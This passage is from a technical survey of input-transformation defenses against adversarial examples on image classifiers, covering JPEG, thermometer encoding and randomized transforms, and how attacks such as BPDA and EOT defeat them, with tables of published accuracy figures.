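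Aydemir and colleagues compared JPEG with JPEG2000, which uses wavelets instead of separate blocks and so leaves no visible block edges. They attacked Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 pictures. At the strongest compression their tools allowed, JPEG2000 did better under every attack, but it also removed more information, shrinking files to about 5 KB while JPEG reached only 9 to 11.5 KB. When they matched the two methods on distortion, each did better in some comparisons. Their tables don't include accuracy on clean pictures after compression, so we don't know how much the compression lowers it.

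| Cleaner | Attack, computed without the cleaner (budget on the 0 to 255 scale) | Accuracy without cleaner | Accuracy with cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75, ImageNet | Fast gradient sign, 1 | 23% | 48% |
| JPEG, quality 75, ImageNet | Fast gradient sign, 5 | 11% | 26% |
| JPEG, quality 75, ImageNet | Fast gradient sign, 10 | 9% | 17% |
| JPEG with 81 votes, CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign, about 5 | 29.0% | 79.6% |
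| JPEG with 81 votes, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
| SHIELD, ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner l2 | 10.3% | 71.9% |
| SHIELD, ImageNet | Iterated fast gradient sign, 4 | 7.5% | 65.6% |
| JPEG, maximum compression, ImageNet | Iterated fast gradient sign, 15 | 1.6% | 22.9% |
| JPEG2000, maximum compression, ImageNet | Iterated fast gradient sign, 15 | 1.6% | 51.1% |

Every attacker in the table knew the weights of the original network but nothing about the cleaner. SHIELD calls this setting "gray-box", and the "black-box" attackers in its experiments knew even less.

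The highest figures are also partly due to fragile adversarial examples. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, as Das and colleagues configured it, look for the smallest change that flips the label, so the resulting images lie just across a class boundary and almost any disturbance sends them back. JPEG at quality 100, the mildest setting, raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 10.29% to 74.37%. SHIELD's claim to eliminate up to 94% of black-box attacks and 98% of gray-box attacks therefore reflects how fragile those adversarial examples were as much as how well JPEG cleans images.

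Both papers considered an attacker who knows about the compression. In 2017 Das and colleagues suggested that the defender could respond by switching to a different combination of quality settings. In 2018 they named two attacks that might get past the rounding but ran neither. They doubted that one of them would work against SHIELD's randomness.

### Getting a gradient through the rounding

One of those two attacks was the simplest form of BPDA, in which Athalye and colleagues use the identity as the stand-in. Since g(x) ≈ x and the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1, the attacker pretends on the backward pass that the cleaner did nothing:

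∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker cleans the current picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. This is also called the identity form or the straight-through estimator.

Under 2-bit rounding, the classifier receives a pixel at 40 as 0. If the gradient at the cleaned picture shows that raising this pixel would increase the loss, the attacker moves it to 41, then 42, and the classifier still receives 0. At 43 it receives 85. The true gradient was zero throughout and would have left the pixel at 40. If the jump turns out to lower the loss, the next gradient can push the pixel back. Using the cleaned picture's gradient is a crude approximation at every step, and Athalye and colleagues note that the attack often needs more iterations as a result.

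The attack has to use the real cleaner in its forward pass. An attacker who replaces the cleaner with the identity function in both the forward and backward passes attacks only the bare classifier, as the first JPEG evaluations did.

Shin and Song (2017), as summarized by Das and colleagues, replaced JPEG's rounding step with a differentiable approximation and kept the other steps, because rounding is the only one without a useful gradient. One such approximation is r + (w − r)³, where w is the divided weight and r is its nearest whole number. Its slope is zero at whole numbers and steepest halfway between them, so the gradient is strongest for weights that a small change can push over a rounding threshold. The gradient also carries information that the identity approximation loses, such as which patterns the table suppresses most. Shin and Song optimized over several quality settings at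 once so that the picture would still fool the classifier if the attacker guessed the setting wrong.

### Later tests

Guo and colleagues (2018) tested five transformations on ImageNet, including JPEG, bit-depth reduction and some random ones, and the best kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack they tried. Athalye and colleagues defeated all five, using the identity form for JPEG and bit-depth reduction. Against the strongest of the five, they reduced accuracy to 0%, and every picture received the wrong label they had chosen. They did not publish separate figures for JPEG and bit-depth reduction.

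Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) tested JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction separately in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*. They used 100 ImageNet pictures that Inception v3 classified correctly. After 50 rounds of the identity form of the attack, accuracy was below 5% with JPEG, with bit-depth reduction and with SHIELD, and the model chose the attacker's target class more than 90% of the time. The sample was small, and the attack could make a large root-mean-square change of up to 0.05, or about 13 levels per value. But the same three cleaners had looked strong against attackers who ignored them. Sharad and colleagues got a similar result for bit-depth reduction on another 100 ImageNet pictures, where fewer than 20 iterations raised the average probability of the attacker's chosen class to 0.8.

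Another test of SHIELD shows why targeted success is a poor measure of a defense. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) tests a targeted PGD attack that was computed on a network outside the ensemble and left JPEG out of its gradient. The attack never produced its target label, but it cut the accuracy of two versions of the ensemble from 63.3% to 38.1% and from 77% to 42.3%. The paper also tests an adaptive attack with differentiable JPEG, and concludes that SHIELD resists white-box targeted attacks better when its networks have less correlated weights. That improvement comes from how the networks are trained, and JPEG matters mainly as a source of varied training data.

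Feature Distillation, a JPEG variant that replaces the standard quantization table with one tuned to what neural networks use, held out longer. After 50 rounds of the attack's identity form, Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy of about 40% and targeted success below 20%. They attribute this to how much the defense alters the picture. By their measure, it changed pictures more than three times as much as SHIELD did, so g(x) ≈ x is a bad assumption and the identity is a bad stand-in for the defense. This explains why the attack struggled, but it doesn't make the cleaned picture safer, because an attacker could use a better stand-in, such as a differentiable JPEG with the tuned table.

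Qiu and colleagues then combined Feature Distillation with a random distortion that drops and shifts pixels. Accuracy stayed at 58% under the identity form combined with averaging over random draws. They also tried a cruder attack that computed gradients through the random distortion alone and tested each result on the full pipeline until one succeeded. Accuracy was 40% after 50 rounds. After 10,000 rounds it was 8%, with 90% targeted success. Applying the compression three times kept targeted success below 50% through 10,000 rounds, but this attack left the compression out of its gradients, so a better one would probably succeed more often.

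The 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours, and Qiu and colleagues consider an attack that slow impractical. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument, reasoning that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

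## Testing thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, turned each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones and trained the classifier on these rows. Unlike most cleaners, this encoding cannot go in front of an existing network. It also needs a different attack because its output is not a picture. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction return a picture much like their input, so an attacker can use the identity in their place on the backward pass.

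### A row of switches for each pixel

Thermometer encoding is based on the linear explanation of adversarial examples, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the papers on both. Buckman and colleagues wanted to stop the network's output from changing in proportion to each pixel value.

An encoding with l levels gives a pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, a row of l entries:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

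With 10 levels, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. A brightness of 0.66 exceeds the first six, so its code is 1111110000. The code for 0.76 is 1111111000, which differs from the code for 0.66 in one entry. The code for 0.96 differs from it in three, so similar brightnesses have similar codes.

The first layer of an ordinary network multiplies the pixel value by a weight, so a pixel twice as bright contributes twice as much. After encoding, each entry has its own weight, and a pixel at 0.66 contributes the sum of the first six weights. Weights can be negative, so the contribution can rise and fall as the pixel gets brighter. Buckman and colleagues present evidence that their networks learned less linear class boundaries.

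The encoding also discards the same detail as rounding each value down to one of ten levels. With a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), an attacker can move a pixel from 0.66 to anywhere between 0.629 and 0.691 without changing its code. A pixel at 0.68 can reach 0.711, which switches on the seventh entry. If pixel values were uniformly distributed, about 56% of them would be close enough to a threshold for the attacker to change one entry, and the attacker could not change two entries for any pixel.

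### LS-PGA and the first results

As with JPEG's rounding, the derivative of each entry is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD has no gradient to follow. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed an attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), that searches over codes instead of pixel values. For each pixel, it keeps an adjustable score for every level within the budget. It converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 and feeds the network the weighted average of the corresponding codes. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so the attack can use gradients to adjust them. As it runs, the attack gradually concentrates the weights until one level dominates.

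On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031, the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy under this attack. Adding adversarial training with 7 steps of LS-PGA raised accuracy to about 80%. The abstract of *Thermometer Encoding* reports this as an increase in the state of the art from 50.00% to 79.16%. That 50.00% is the earlier record, not the score of the encoding alone, and it matches the accuracy Mądry and colleagues measured for their own network under 7-step PGD.

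Both results would have been remarkable. The first would have meant that changing the input format, with no training on attacks, protects a network about as well as adversarial training does.

### Signs that an attack has no useful gradient

Buckman and colleagues also ran a black-box test. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary adversarially trained network and gave them to the encoded, adversarially trained one. The encoded network's accuracy fell to 67%, 13 points lower than under the white-box attack.

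A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so it could have submitted the same pictures. The model's robust accuracy was therefore at most 67%, and LS-PGA had missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the test pictures. Athalye and colleagues took this as a symptom of shattered gradients, their term for gradients that are missing or wrong because of an operation in the defense.

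Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because it lacks a good gradient, shown in the first five rows below. The last two rows are signs that Carlini (2024) uses in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, and they need only the defense paper's own accuracy figures.

| Result in the evaluation | Why a working attack would not produce it |
|---|---|
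| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack can do at least as well, so it is probably stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker can run the black-box attack too |
| Accuracy stays above 0% with no limit on the change | The attacker can swap in a picture of another class |
| Random sampling of 100,000 or more points finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses | Following a good gradient should beat blind search |
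| Accuracy barely falls as the budget grows | A larger budget allows all the old perturbations and many new ones |
| Accuracy is above chance at an l-infinity budget of 0.5 | The attacker can turn every picture into the same solid grey |
| Accuracy is higher under attack than without one | The attacker can submit the picture unchanged |

Any of these signs is a reason to distrust the reported number, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the number is right. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case, and an evaluator can also miss the second sign by choosing a weak black-box attack.

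### A smooth stand-in for the backward pass

The identity function cannot replace the encoder, because the encoder turns one number into ten. So Athalye and colleagues used the general form of BPDA, which works on any layer without a useful gradient. On the backward pass only, the attacker replaces the layer with a differentiable function that roughly matches it.

For thermometer encoding, they built the stand-in by removing the jump from each entry. An entry switches on when x − k/l becomes positive, so the stand-in keeps that difference and limits it to the range from 0 to 1:

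τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

At x = 0.66 with 10 levels, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up to a whole number recovers the code 1111110000. (The formula in Athalye and colleagues' paper rounds down, which would give all zeros and must be a slip.)

The slope of each entry of τ̂ is 1 where x is above the threshold and 0 where it is below. By the chain rule, the gradient for a pixel is then the sum of the loss gradients of all the entries that are switched on:

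∂L/∂x ≈ Σ ∂L/∂τₖ, over all k with k/l < x

One step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Encode the current picture with the real τ, run the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate as far as the encoded entries, which is ordinary calculus.
3. Add up the gradients of the switched-on entries for each pixel.
4. Move each pixel by a small amount in the direction of that sum, and project back into the budget.

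The approximation is crude because, for a pixel at 0.68, the sum covers entries 1 to 6, but the attacker can change only the seventh within the budget. Neighbouring entries describe similar brightnesses, so their gradients probably agree often enough to push the pixel the right way. Once the pixel passes 0.7, the sum also includes the seventh entry.

As with JPEG, the real encoder has to stay in the forward pass. An attacker who uses τ̂ in both the forward and backward passes gives the network rows such as 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, which it was never trained on, and optimizes against its outputs for those rows. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective against thermometer encoding. LS-PGA has a milder version of the same problem because its mixtures contain fractions until the weights sharpen, which may be part of why it was weak.

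### What remained under BPDA

| CIFAR-10 model | Attack | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding alone | LS-PGA | 0.031 | 50% |
| Encoding alone | BPDA | 0.015 | 1% |
| Encoding alone | BPDA | 0.031 | 0% |
| Encoding with adversarial training | LS-PGA | 0.031 | 80% |
| Encoding with adversarial training | BPDA | 0.031 | 30% |
| Adversarial training without encoding | PGD | 0.031 | about 50% |

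Without adversarial training, the encoded network was no more robust than a standard one. For the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the 80% under LS-PGA, so Buckman and colleagues had reported their result correctly, but LS-PGA was a weak attack.

The encoded network also did worse than one adversarially trained on plain pixels. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in its training, LS-PGA. If a training attack is weak, the network can lower its training loss by becoming harder for that attack to fool, without becoming harder to fool in general. Training on LS-PGA examples raised the encoded network's accuracy under BPDA from 0% to 30%, but training on PGD examples helps an ordinary network much more.

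This comparison changes both the input format and the training attack, so it can't show how much of the 20-point gap comes from each. An encoded network trained against BPDA might come close to 50%, but nothing in these results suggests that the encoding would add to that.

### Attacks that never use the defense's gradient

The stand-in was an approximation, so the defense's true accuracy under attack could have been lower than 30%. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) showed in *NATTACK* that it was, with an attack that uses only the network's output probabilities.

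NATTACK adjusts the centre of a bell-shaped distribution of pictures, all of which it forces into the perturbation budget. Each round, it draws 300 samples, measures how close each one comes to being misclassified, and moves the centre toward the better ones, for up to 600 rounds. This gets around the jumps in the encoding because the average loss over the distribution changes smoothly, even though the loss for a single picture changes in steps. For example, if the distribution for one pixel is centred on 0.68, some samples fall above the threshold at 0.7 and some below, and a small shift of the centre changes the proportion smoothly.

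Li and colleagues measure an attack's success rate only on pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack. So the robust accuracy in the last column is the clean accuracy multiplied by the attack's failure rate.

| CIFAR-10 model, budget 0.031 | Clean accuracy | ZOO success | QL success | White-box success | NATTACK success | Accuracy left after NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
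| Encoding alone | 92.8% | 0% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Encoding with adversarial training | 88.5% | 0% | 42.3% | 76.1% | 91.2% | about 8% |
| Adversarial training without encoding | 87.3% | 16.9% | 40.3% | 46.9% | 47.9% | about 45% |

The encoded network with adversarial training kept about 8% accuracy, compared with the 80% claimed for it. A black-box attack lowered accuracy 15 points more than BPDA did, the same warning sign that had revealed LS-PGA's weakness. On a network with adversarial training but no encoding, the two attacks agree to within a point, as expected when the gradient is sound.

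The other two columns show how much the choice of black-box attack matters. ZOO estimates the gradient numerically from the network's outputs and failed on every picture, most likely because the small changes it tries leave the code unchanged. QL also averages over random samples but uses them to estimate a gradient for PGD, and it reached 42.3% on the adversarially trained version. Li and colleagues then changed QL one piece at a time on that model. Moving the projection into the loss raised its success to 54.7%, searching over a transformed version of the pixels raised it to 83.3%, and standardizing the losses in each round raised it to 90.9%. None of these changes used knowledge of the encoding.

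An attacker can also avoid needing the defended model's gradient by training a substitute for the model. In *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), Hashemi, Cusack and Keller attacked the encoded, adversarially trained network that Athalye and colleagues had built, using only its raw class scores. They made eight copies of the CIFAR-10 test set with increasing amounts of random noise and recorded the network's scores on every picture. They then trained ordinary, differentiable networks to reproduce those scores. Training on noisy pictures taught these substitutes how the scores change around each original picture. Finally, they ran an optimizer on the substitutes to find adversarial examples and checked each one on the real model.

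With four copies, this attack fooled the model on all 100 test pictures, taking about 69 seconds for each. This is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' result because the attack didn't limit the change in each value to 0.031. The changes had an average l2 norm of 2.79, whereas shifting every value by 8/255 (about 0.031) gives a norm of about 1.74. Any classifier should fail if the attacker can change the picture enough, so the 100% success rate doesn't measure the model's accuracy within the original limit.

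The more useful finding for evaluators is that older black-box attacks did badly on the same model. One trains a copy of the model using only the model's labels, starting from 150 pictures. It succeeded 1% of the time at 8/255 and 69% at 64/255, a change large enough that people struggle to recognize the pictures. Examples built on four ordinary networks together succeeded at most 39% of the time, even with changes more than twice as large as those of Hashemi and colleagues. Yet Buckman and colleagues' own transfer test had worked well enough to reveal the problem, probably because its source network had been adversarially trained. Li and colleagues also found that examples made on adversarially trained networks transferred fairly well to other defenses, so a transfer test should include at least one such network.

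### Later defenses that round

Discretizing values inside the network instead of at the input doesn't remove the weakness. SafetyNet, by Lu and colleagues, sorts the outputs of a late layer into a few bins and passes them to a separate detector, whose gradient is also useless to an attacker. Hashemi and colleagues built their own version for MNIST and trained copies of both the classifier and the detector. Their attack got past both on 98 of 100 pictures, again with no fixed budget.

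A more recent case shows that BPDA can also make an attack weaker. Carlini examined a defense accepted at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading security conference. Its paper already showed the last two signs in the table above. It claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier can exceed 10%, and it reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without (83%). The authors explained that the defense removes noise from its inputs. Carlini replied that, in that case, leaving the images unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

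The evaluation code applied BPDA to the cleaning step, even though that step had a usable gradient. Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%. The authors then released code with an extra step that was not in the paper, which rounds values to a whole number or to one decimal place depending on the budget. The rounding function was only nominally differentiable, but this time they had left BPDA out. Carlini applied BPDA to the rounding, again by changing one line, and broke the defense a second time. A third version, with about 300 changed lines, failed when he commented out one of them.

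An evaluator therefore can't rely on always using BPDA or never using it. Athalye and colleagues note that it can help even on a differentiable layer, if the stand-in gives a more useful gradient than the true one. It is safest to run the attack with and without BPDA for each part of the cleaner, and to count a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly in every run.

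## Testing random resizing, total variation minimization and image quilting

Unlike JPEG compression and thermometer encoding, some cleaners draw new random numbers on every run, so even a white-box attacker can't know exactly what the classifier will receive. Two papers from late 2017 built ImageNet defenses on this idea. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana et al., 2017) tested random cropping, total variation minimization and image quilting alongside JPEG and bit-depth reduction. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2017) resized and padded each picture at random.

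### How the four transformations work

The cropping and rescaling defense cuts 30 squares of 90 by 90 pixels from random places in a 224 by 224 picture, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions for them. The crops change the position and scale for which an attacker computes a perturbation.

Total variation minimization throws away about half of the pixel values at random and fills in the gaps with the smoothest picture that fits the rest. Let X be 1 for each value the cleaner keeps and 0 for the others. The cleaned picture is the z that minimizes

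‖X ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the first term compares z with the input x only at the kept values. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns in each colour channel. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.03. (Their printed formula has 1 − X in place of X, which must be a slip because it would fit z to the discarded values.) If an attacker makes the pixels in a patch of sky alternate between 92 and 108, the smoothest fit is close to 100 everywhere. But shifting the whole patch by 8 levels adds almost nothing to the total variation, so the shift remains.

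Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a bank of one million patches, each 5 by 5 pixels, taken from clean ImageNet training pictures. At each point on a grid, the method finds the ten patches closest to the input and picks one at random. It then joins overlapping patches along the seam where they differ least. Every pixel in the output comes from a clean picture, so the attacker cannot set any of them directly but can still influence which patches are closest.

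Xie and colleagues' defense is simpler. It enlarges a 299 by 299 picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible combinations. The classifier needs no retraining, and with the defense it still correctly classified 97.3% to 99.3% of the unattacked pictures it had classified correctly without it.

### The first evaluations

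Guo and colleagues first put their cleaning methods in front of an ordinary ResNet-50, which had 76% accuracy on clean pictures, and made adversarial pictures against the network alone. With cropping, the network classified 40% to 60% of the adversarial pictures correctly, and with total variation minimization or quilting, 30% to 40%. Quilting badly hurt accuracy on clean pictures, so they retrained the network on pictures processed by the cleaning methods. With quilting, the retrained network classified 64% to 66% of the same adversarial pictures correctly, compared with 70% of clean ones.

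Those adversarial pictures were made for a different set of weights. When the attacker had the retrained network but still didn't know about the cleaner, accuracy with quilting fell to between 31% and 40%. The table gives accuracy in this setting, for perturbations whose l2 length averages 6% of the picture's. The last column gives the accuracy of a network that Tramèr and others trained on one-step adversarial examples from several networks.

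| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterated fast gradient sign | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner l2 | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The cleaners look far better than adversarial training against the three iterative attacks. However, the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but only half of each cleaning pipeline, and Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this gave the cleaners an advantage.

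Guo and colleagues did not attack the full pipeline, but they expected such an attack to be hard for two reasons. Quilting and total variation minimization are difficult to differentiate. Both are also random, so the attacker needs a perturbation that works for the whole distribution of pictures the cleaner might produce. Guo and colleagues considered randomness "particularly crucial" and recommended that a strong cleaner be both random and difficult to differentiate.

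Xie and colleagues tested attackers who knew about their defense. One attacker computed the attack for a single fixed pattern, with the picture in the centre of the frame. On Inception-v3, the Carlini-Wagner attack cut accuracy to 1.1% for that pattern, but accuracy was 97.4% when the defense drew its patterns at random. A stronger attacker optimized against 21 fixed patterns at once, which cut accuracy to 0.6% on those patterns and 62.9% on random ones.

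The lowest figure for Inception-v3, 32.8%, came from the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, also computed on the 21 patterns. A one-step attack doing better than an optimizer is normally a warning sign, but this comparison is unfair because the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, while the one-step attack always uses its full budget.

Xie and colleagues thought the strongest attack would consider all 12,528 patterns, which they called "computationally impossible" because fooling so many at once would take extremely long and might never converge. Combined with an adversarially trained network, their defense placed second of 107 entries in the NIPS 2017 defense competition, according to the organizers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the adversarially trained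 network alone. The competition measured resistance to 156 submitted attacks, so it tested whether attacks transfer to this defense, not whether the defense withstands a white-box attack.

### Expectation over transformation

An attacker does not have to deal with each random outcome separately. It is enough to find a perturbation that works on average, and an average can be estimated from a sample, just as a pollster can estimate a vote without asking everyone. Expectation over transformation (EOT) does this with the gradient. If t is a random transformation whose distribution does not depend on x, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

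∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)), for i = 1, …, k

An attack on random resizing goes as follows:

1. Draw k random sizes and positions, and make k resized and padded copies of the current picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each copy and backpropagate it through the padding and resizing to the original pixels.
3. Average the k gradients.
4. Move the picture in the direction of the average's sign, project it back into the budget, and draw k new sizes and positions for the next step.

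Averaging the gradient over more draws makes its sign more reliable. Suppose that raising a certain pixel increases the loss by 1 unit on average, but the gradient varies between draws in a roughly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw then gives the right sign only 63% of the time, so 37% of the pixels like this one move the wrong way. Averaging 10 draws cuts the standard deviation to 0.95 and gives the right sign 85% of the time, and averaging 30 draws gives the right sign 97% of the time.

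If the attacker keeps reusing the same draw, the errors never cancel. The optimizer then finds a perturbation that works for that draw and perhaps for no other, as happened with Xie and colleagues' single-pattern attack. Athalye and colleagues say that the 21-pattern attack also overfitted to its fixed set. Their attack, which drew new patterns at every step, reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% with a budget of 0.031. The 32.8% was measured at a larger budget, 10/255. Accuracy was 0.0% even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all 10 runs, and every picture received the label that the attacker had chosen.

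EOT alone was also enough against cropping and rescaling, which has a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues added BPDA to attack total variation minimization and quilting. The accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest defense fell to 0%. Athalye and colleagues add that quilting may hold up better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works, but a white-box attacker does know.

### How many draws an attacker needs

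Evaluations of random defenses typically use about 10 to 30 draws per attack step, according to *Stochastic Security* (2020). Athalye and colleagues found that 10 draws were enough against a defense that switches off random units inside the network, and they used 30 against cropping and random resizing.

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether the averaging was necessary by rerunning the published attacks with one fresh draw per step. Against random resizing, 200 steps succeeded on 100% of pictures, whereas the original attack had used 1,000 steps of 30 draws each. Against cropping, 1,000 steps succeeded 99.0% of the time after they cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.001.

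This works because the attack averages across its steps instead of within each one. With a fresh draw at each step, the pixel in the calculation above moves the right way 63% of the time and the wrong way 37%, so after 100 steps it has moved about 26 steps in the right direction. A smaller step size keeps the errors from dominating. Reusing the same draws misled Xie and colleagues' attackers. Gao and colleagues conclude that most random cleaners aren't random enough to stop even ordinary PGD, though they don't recommend dropping EOT from evaluations.

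The budget for Athalye and colleagues' attack on Guo and colleagues' defenses is unclear, because their text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 and their summary table gives 0.005. The text equates the budget with a perturbation whose L2 norm is 1% of the picture's, the smallest that Guo and colleagues considered. For a typical picture, that matches 0.005. But Gao and colleagues used 0.05 when they repeated the attack on cropping, which is about 10% of the picture's norm and more than the 6% in the table above. The result of 0% may therefore apply to a larger change than it seems to. This doubt does not affect random resizing, where the budget was the usual 8/255.

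Sharad and colleagues used EOT and BPDA to defeat cropping and two other random cleaners, but with more randomness the attack needed more iterations or larger perturbations. They suggest that an application could safely use such a cleaner as long as attackers must act in real time or can make only very small changes.

### ME-Net and Mixup Inference

ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues (2019), also drops random pixels and fills them in. It treats the picture as a matrix and estimates the missing entries by assuming that the matrix has low rank, meaning a simple overall structure, whereas total variation minimization looks for the smoothest picture. The classifier trains on pictures processed the same way. An attacker can treat ME-Net as a variant of total variation minimization, using fresh random masks for EOT and a stand-in for the reconstruction step.

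Tramèr and colleagues broke ME-Net in their study of thirteen defenses. They also broke Mixup Inference, which blends the input x with each of several randomly chosen pictures s, as λx + (1 − λ)s, and combines the predictions. Mixup Inference is an unusual cleaner because it moves the input far toward a different picture. One lesson they draw from the study is that adding randomness rarely helps unless the defense has a principled reason for it. Gao and colleagues describe the original evaluations of the random defenses that the study covers as inadvertently weak.

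### The barrage of random transforms

If a little randomness is too weak, a defense can add much more, as Raff and colleagues (2019) did in the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). For each input, BaRT picks several transformations from a large pool, applies them in random order and randomizes the settings of each one. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, changes of colour space and denoising among the kinds of transformation in the pool. Raff and colleagues attacked BaRT with PGD, using both EOT and BPDA, and reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet.

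Their evaluation included all the standard components of an adaptive attack, but its BPDA approximations were poor. They had trained a small convolutional network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT, whose code was not public, and tested these approximations on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. At a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 52.3% when the attack used the learned networks' gradients, 36.5% when it approximated every transformation's gradient with that of the identity function, and 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed.

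On a version of BaRT with only differentiable transformations, accuracy was 65.3% under the attack that used learned approximations of the transformations and 26.1% under the attack that used exact gradients. The approximations worked less well partly because each output pixel of the small network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while a crop can move a pixel much further across a 224 by 224 image. Their errors also compound, because the attack has to backpropagate through several transformations in a row.

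Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defense of this kind. They used only transformations with exact gradients or smooth replacements, from a pool of 33, and tuned the settings with an automatic search that maximized accuracy under attack. It looked much stronger than BaRT under the usual attack, but almost all of the difference was due to the attack's weakness.

| Attack on the tuned defense | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
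|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with 10 draws per gradient | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

Standard EOT averages the loss over the draws. The new attack first averages the classifier's raw scores over the draws and then raises the margin of the best wrong class over the correct one:

maximize maxⱼ≠ᵧ F̄ⱼ − F̄ᵧ

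where F̄ is the average score vector and y is the correct class. The gradients of this loss vary less from draw to draw. The attack also reduces the share of the gradient that passes through the network's residual blocks, and combines several momentum terms, which smooth the direction of movement over past steps. Each component mattered. With only the momentum change, accuracy on Imagenette fell to 23%, and with the other two changes but no momentum, it fell to 51%.

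Sitawarin and colleagues explain the gains by the variance of the gradient. In an idealized smooth and convex problem, the error after T steps is on the order of 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures how much the gradient varies between draws, so a large σ slows every attack. The new attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy stopped falling. An evaluator who uses a correct gradient formula with ten draws can therefore still measure 70% accuracy after stopping early or using a noisy loss.

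AutoAttack's variant for random defenses did even worse than its standard version. In a single run on the pictures this variant produced, the defense had 88.6% accuracy, barely below the 89.0% without an attack. One reason is that AutoAttack's components usually stop at the first misclassification, which may be due to chance when the defense is random.

The tuned defense kept about 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. Adversarial training against 50 steps of the new attack raised this to 41.3%, still below the 45.3% of a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method without random transformations. On Imagenette, the same training reached only 8.7%, against 37.1% for Mądry and colleagues' method. Sitawarin and colleagues think a stronger training attack might do better, but they lacked the computing power to run a thousand steps per training picture.

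### Randomness that the classifier has learned to ignore

Gao and colleagues argue that random cleaners have a problem that more randomness can't solve. Random transformations lower clean accuracy, so defenders train the classifier on transformed pictures until it gives the same answer whatever the draw. The classifier F is perfectly invariant if

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every draw t and every picture x

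In that case the cleaner doesn't change the label of any picture, including an attacked one, so any adversarial example for F alone also fools the pipeline. The training that restores clean accuracy therefore also removes the protection.

They prove a version of this for a simple problem. Each input is a single number, normally distributed around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier checks the sign, and the attacker can shift the number by 1. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold to match, and voting over many draws makes its answer stable.

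The table shows results from the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, which measures robust accuracy only on inputs the classifier got right before the attack. Multiplying this by clean accuracy gives the last column, the share of all inputs the classifier still classifies correctly under attack.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust, among inputs correct before the attack | Robust, among all inputs |
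|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
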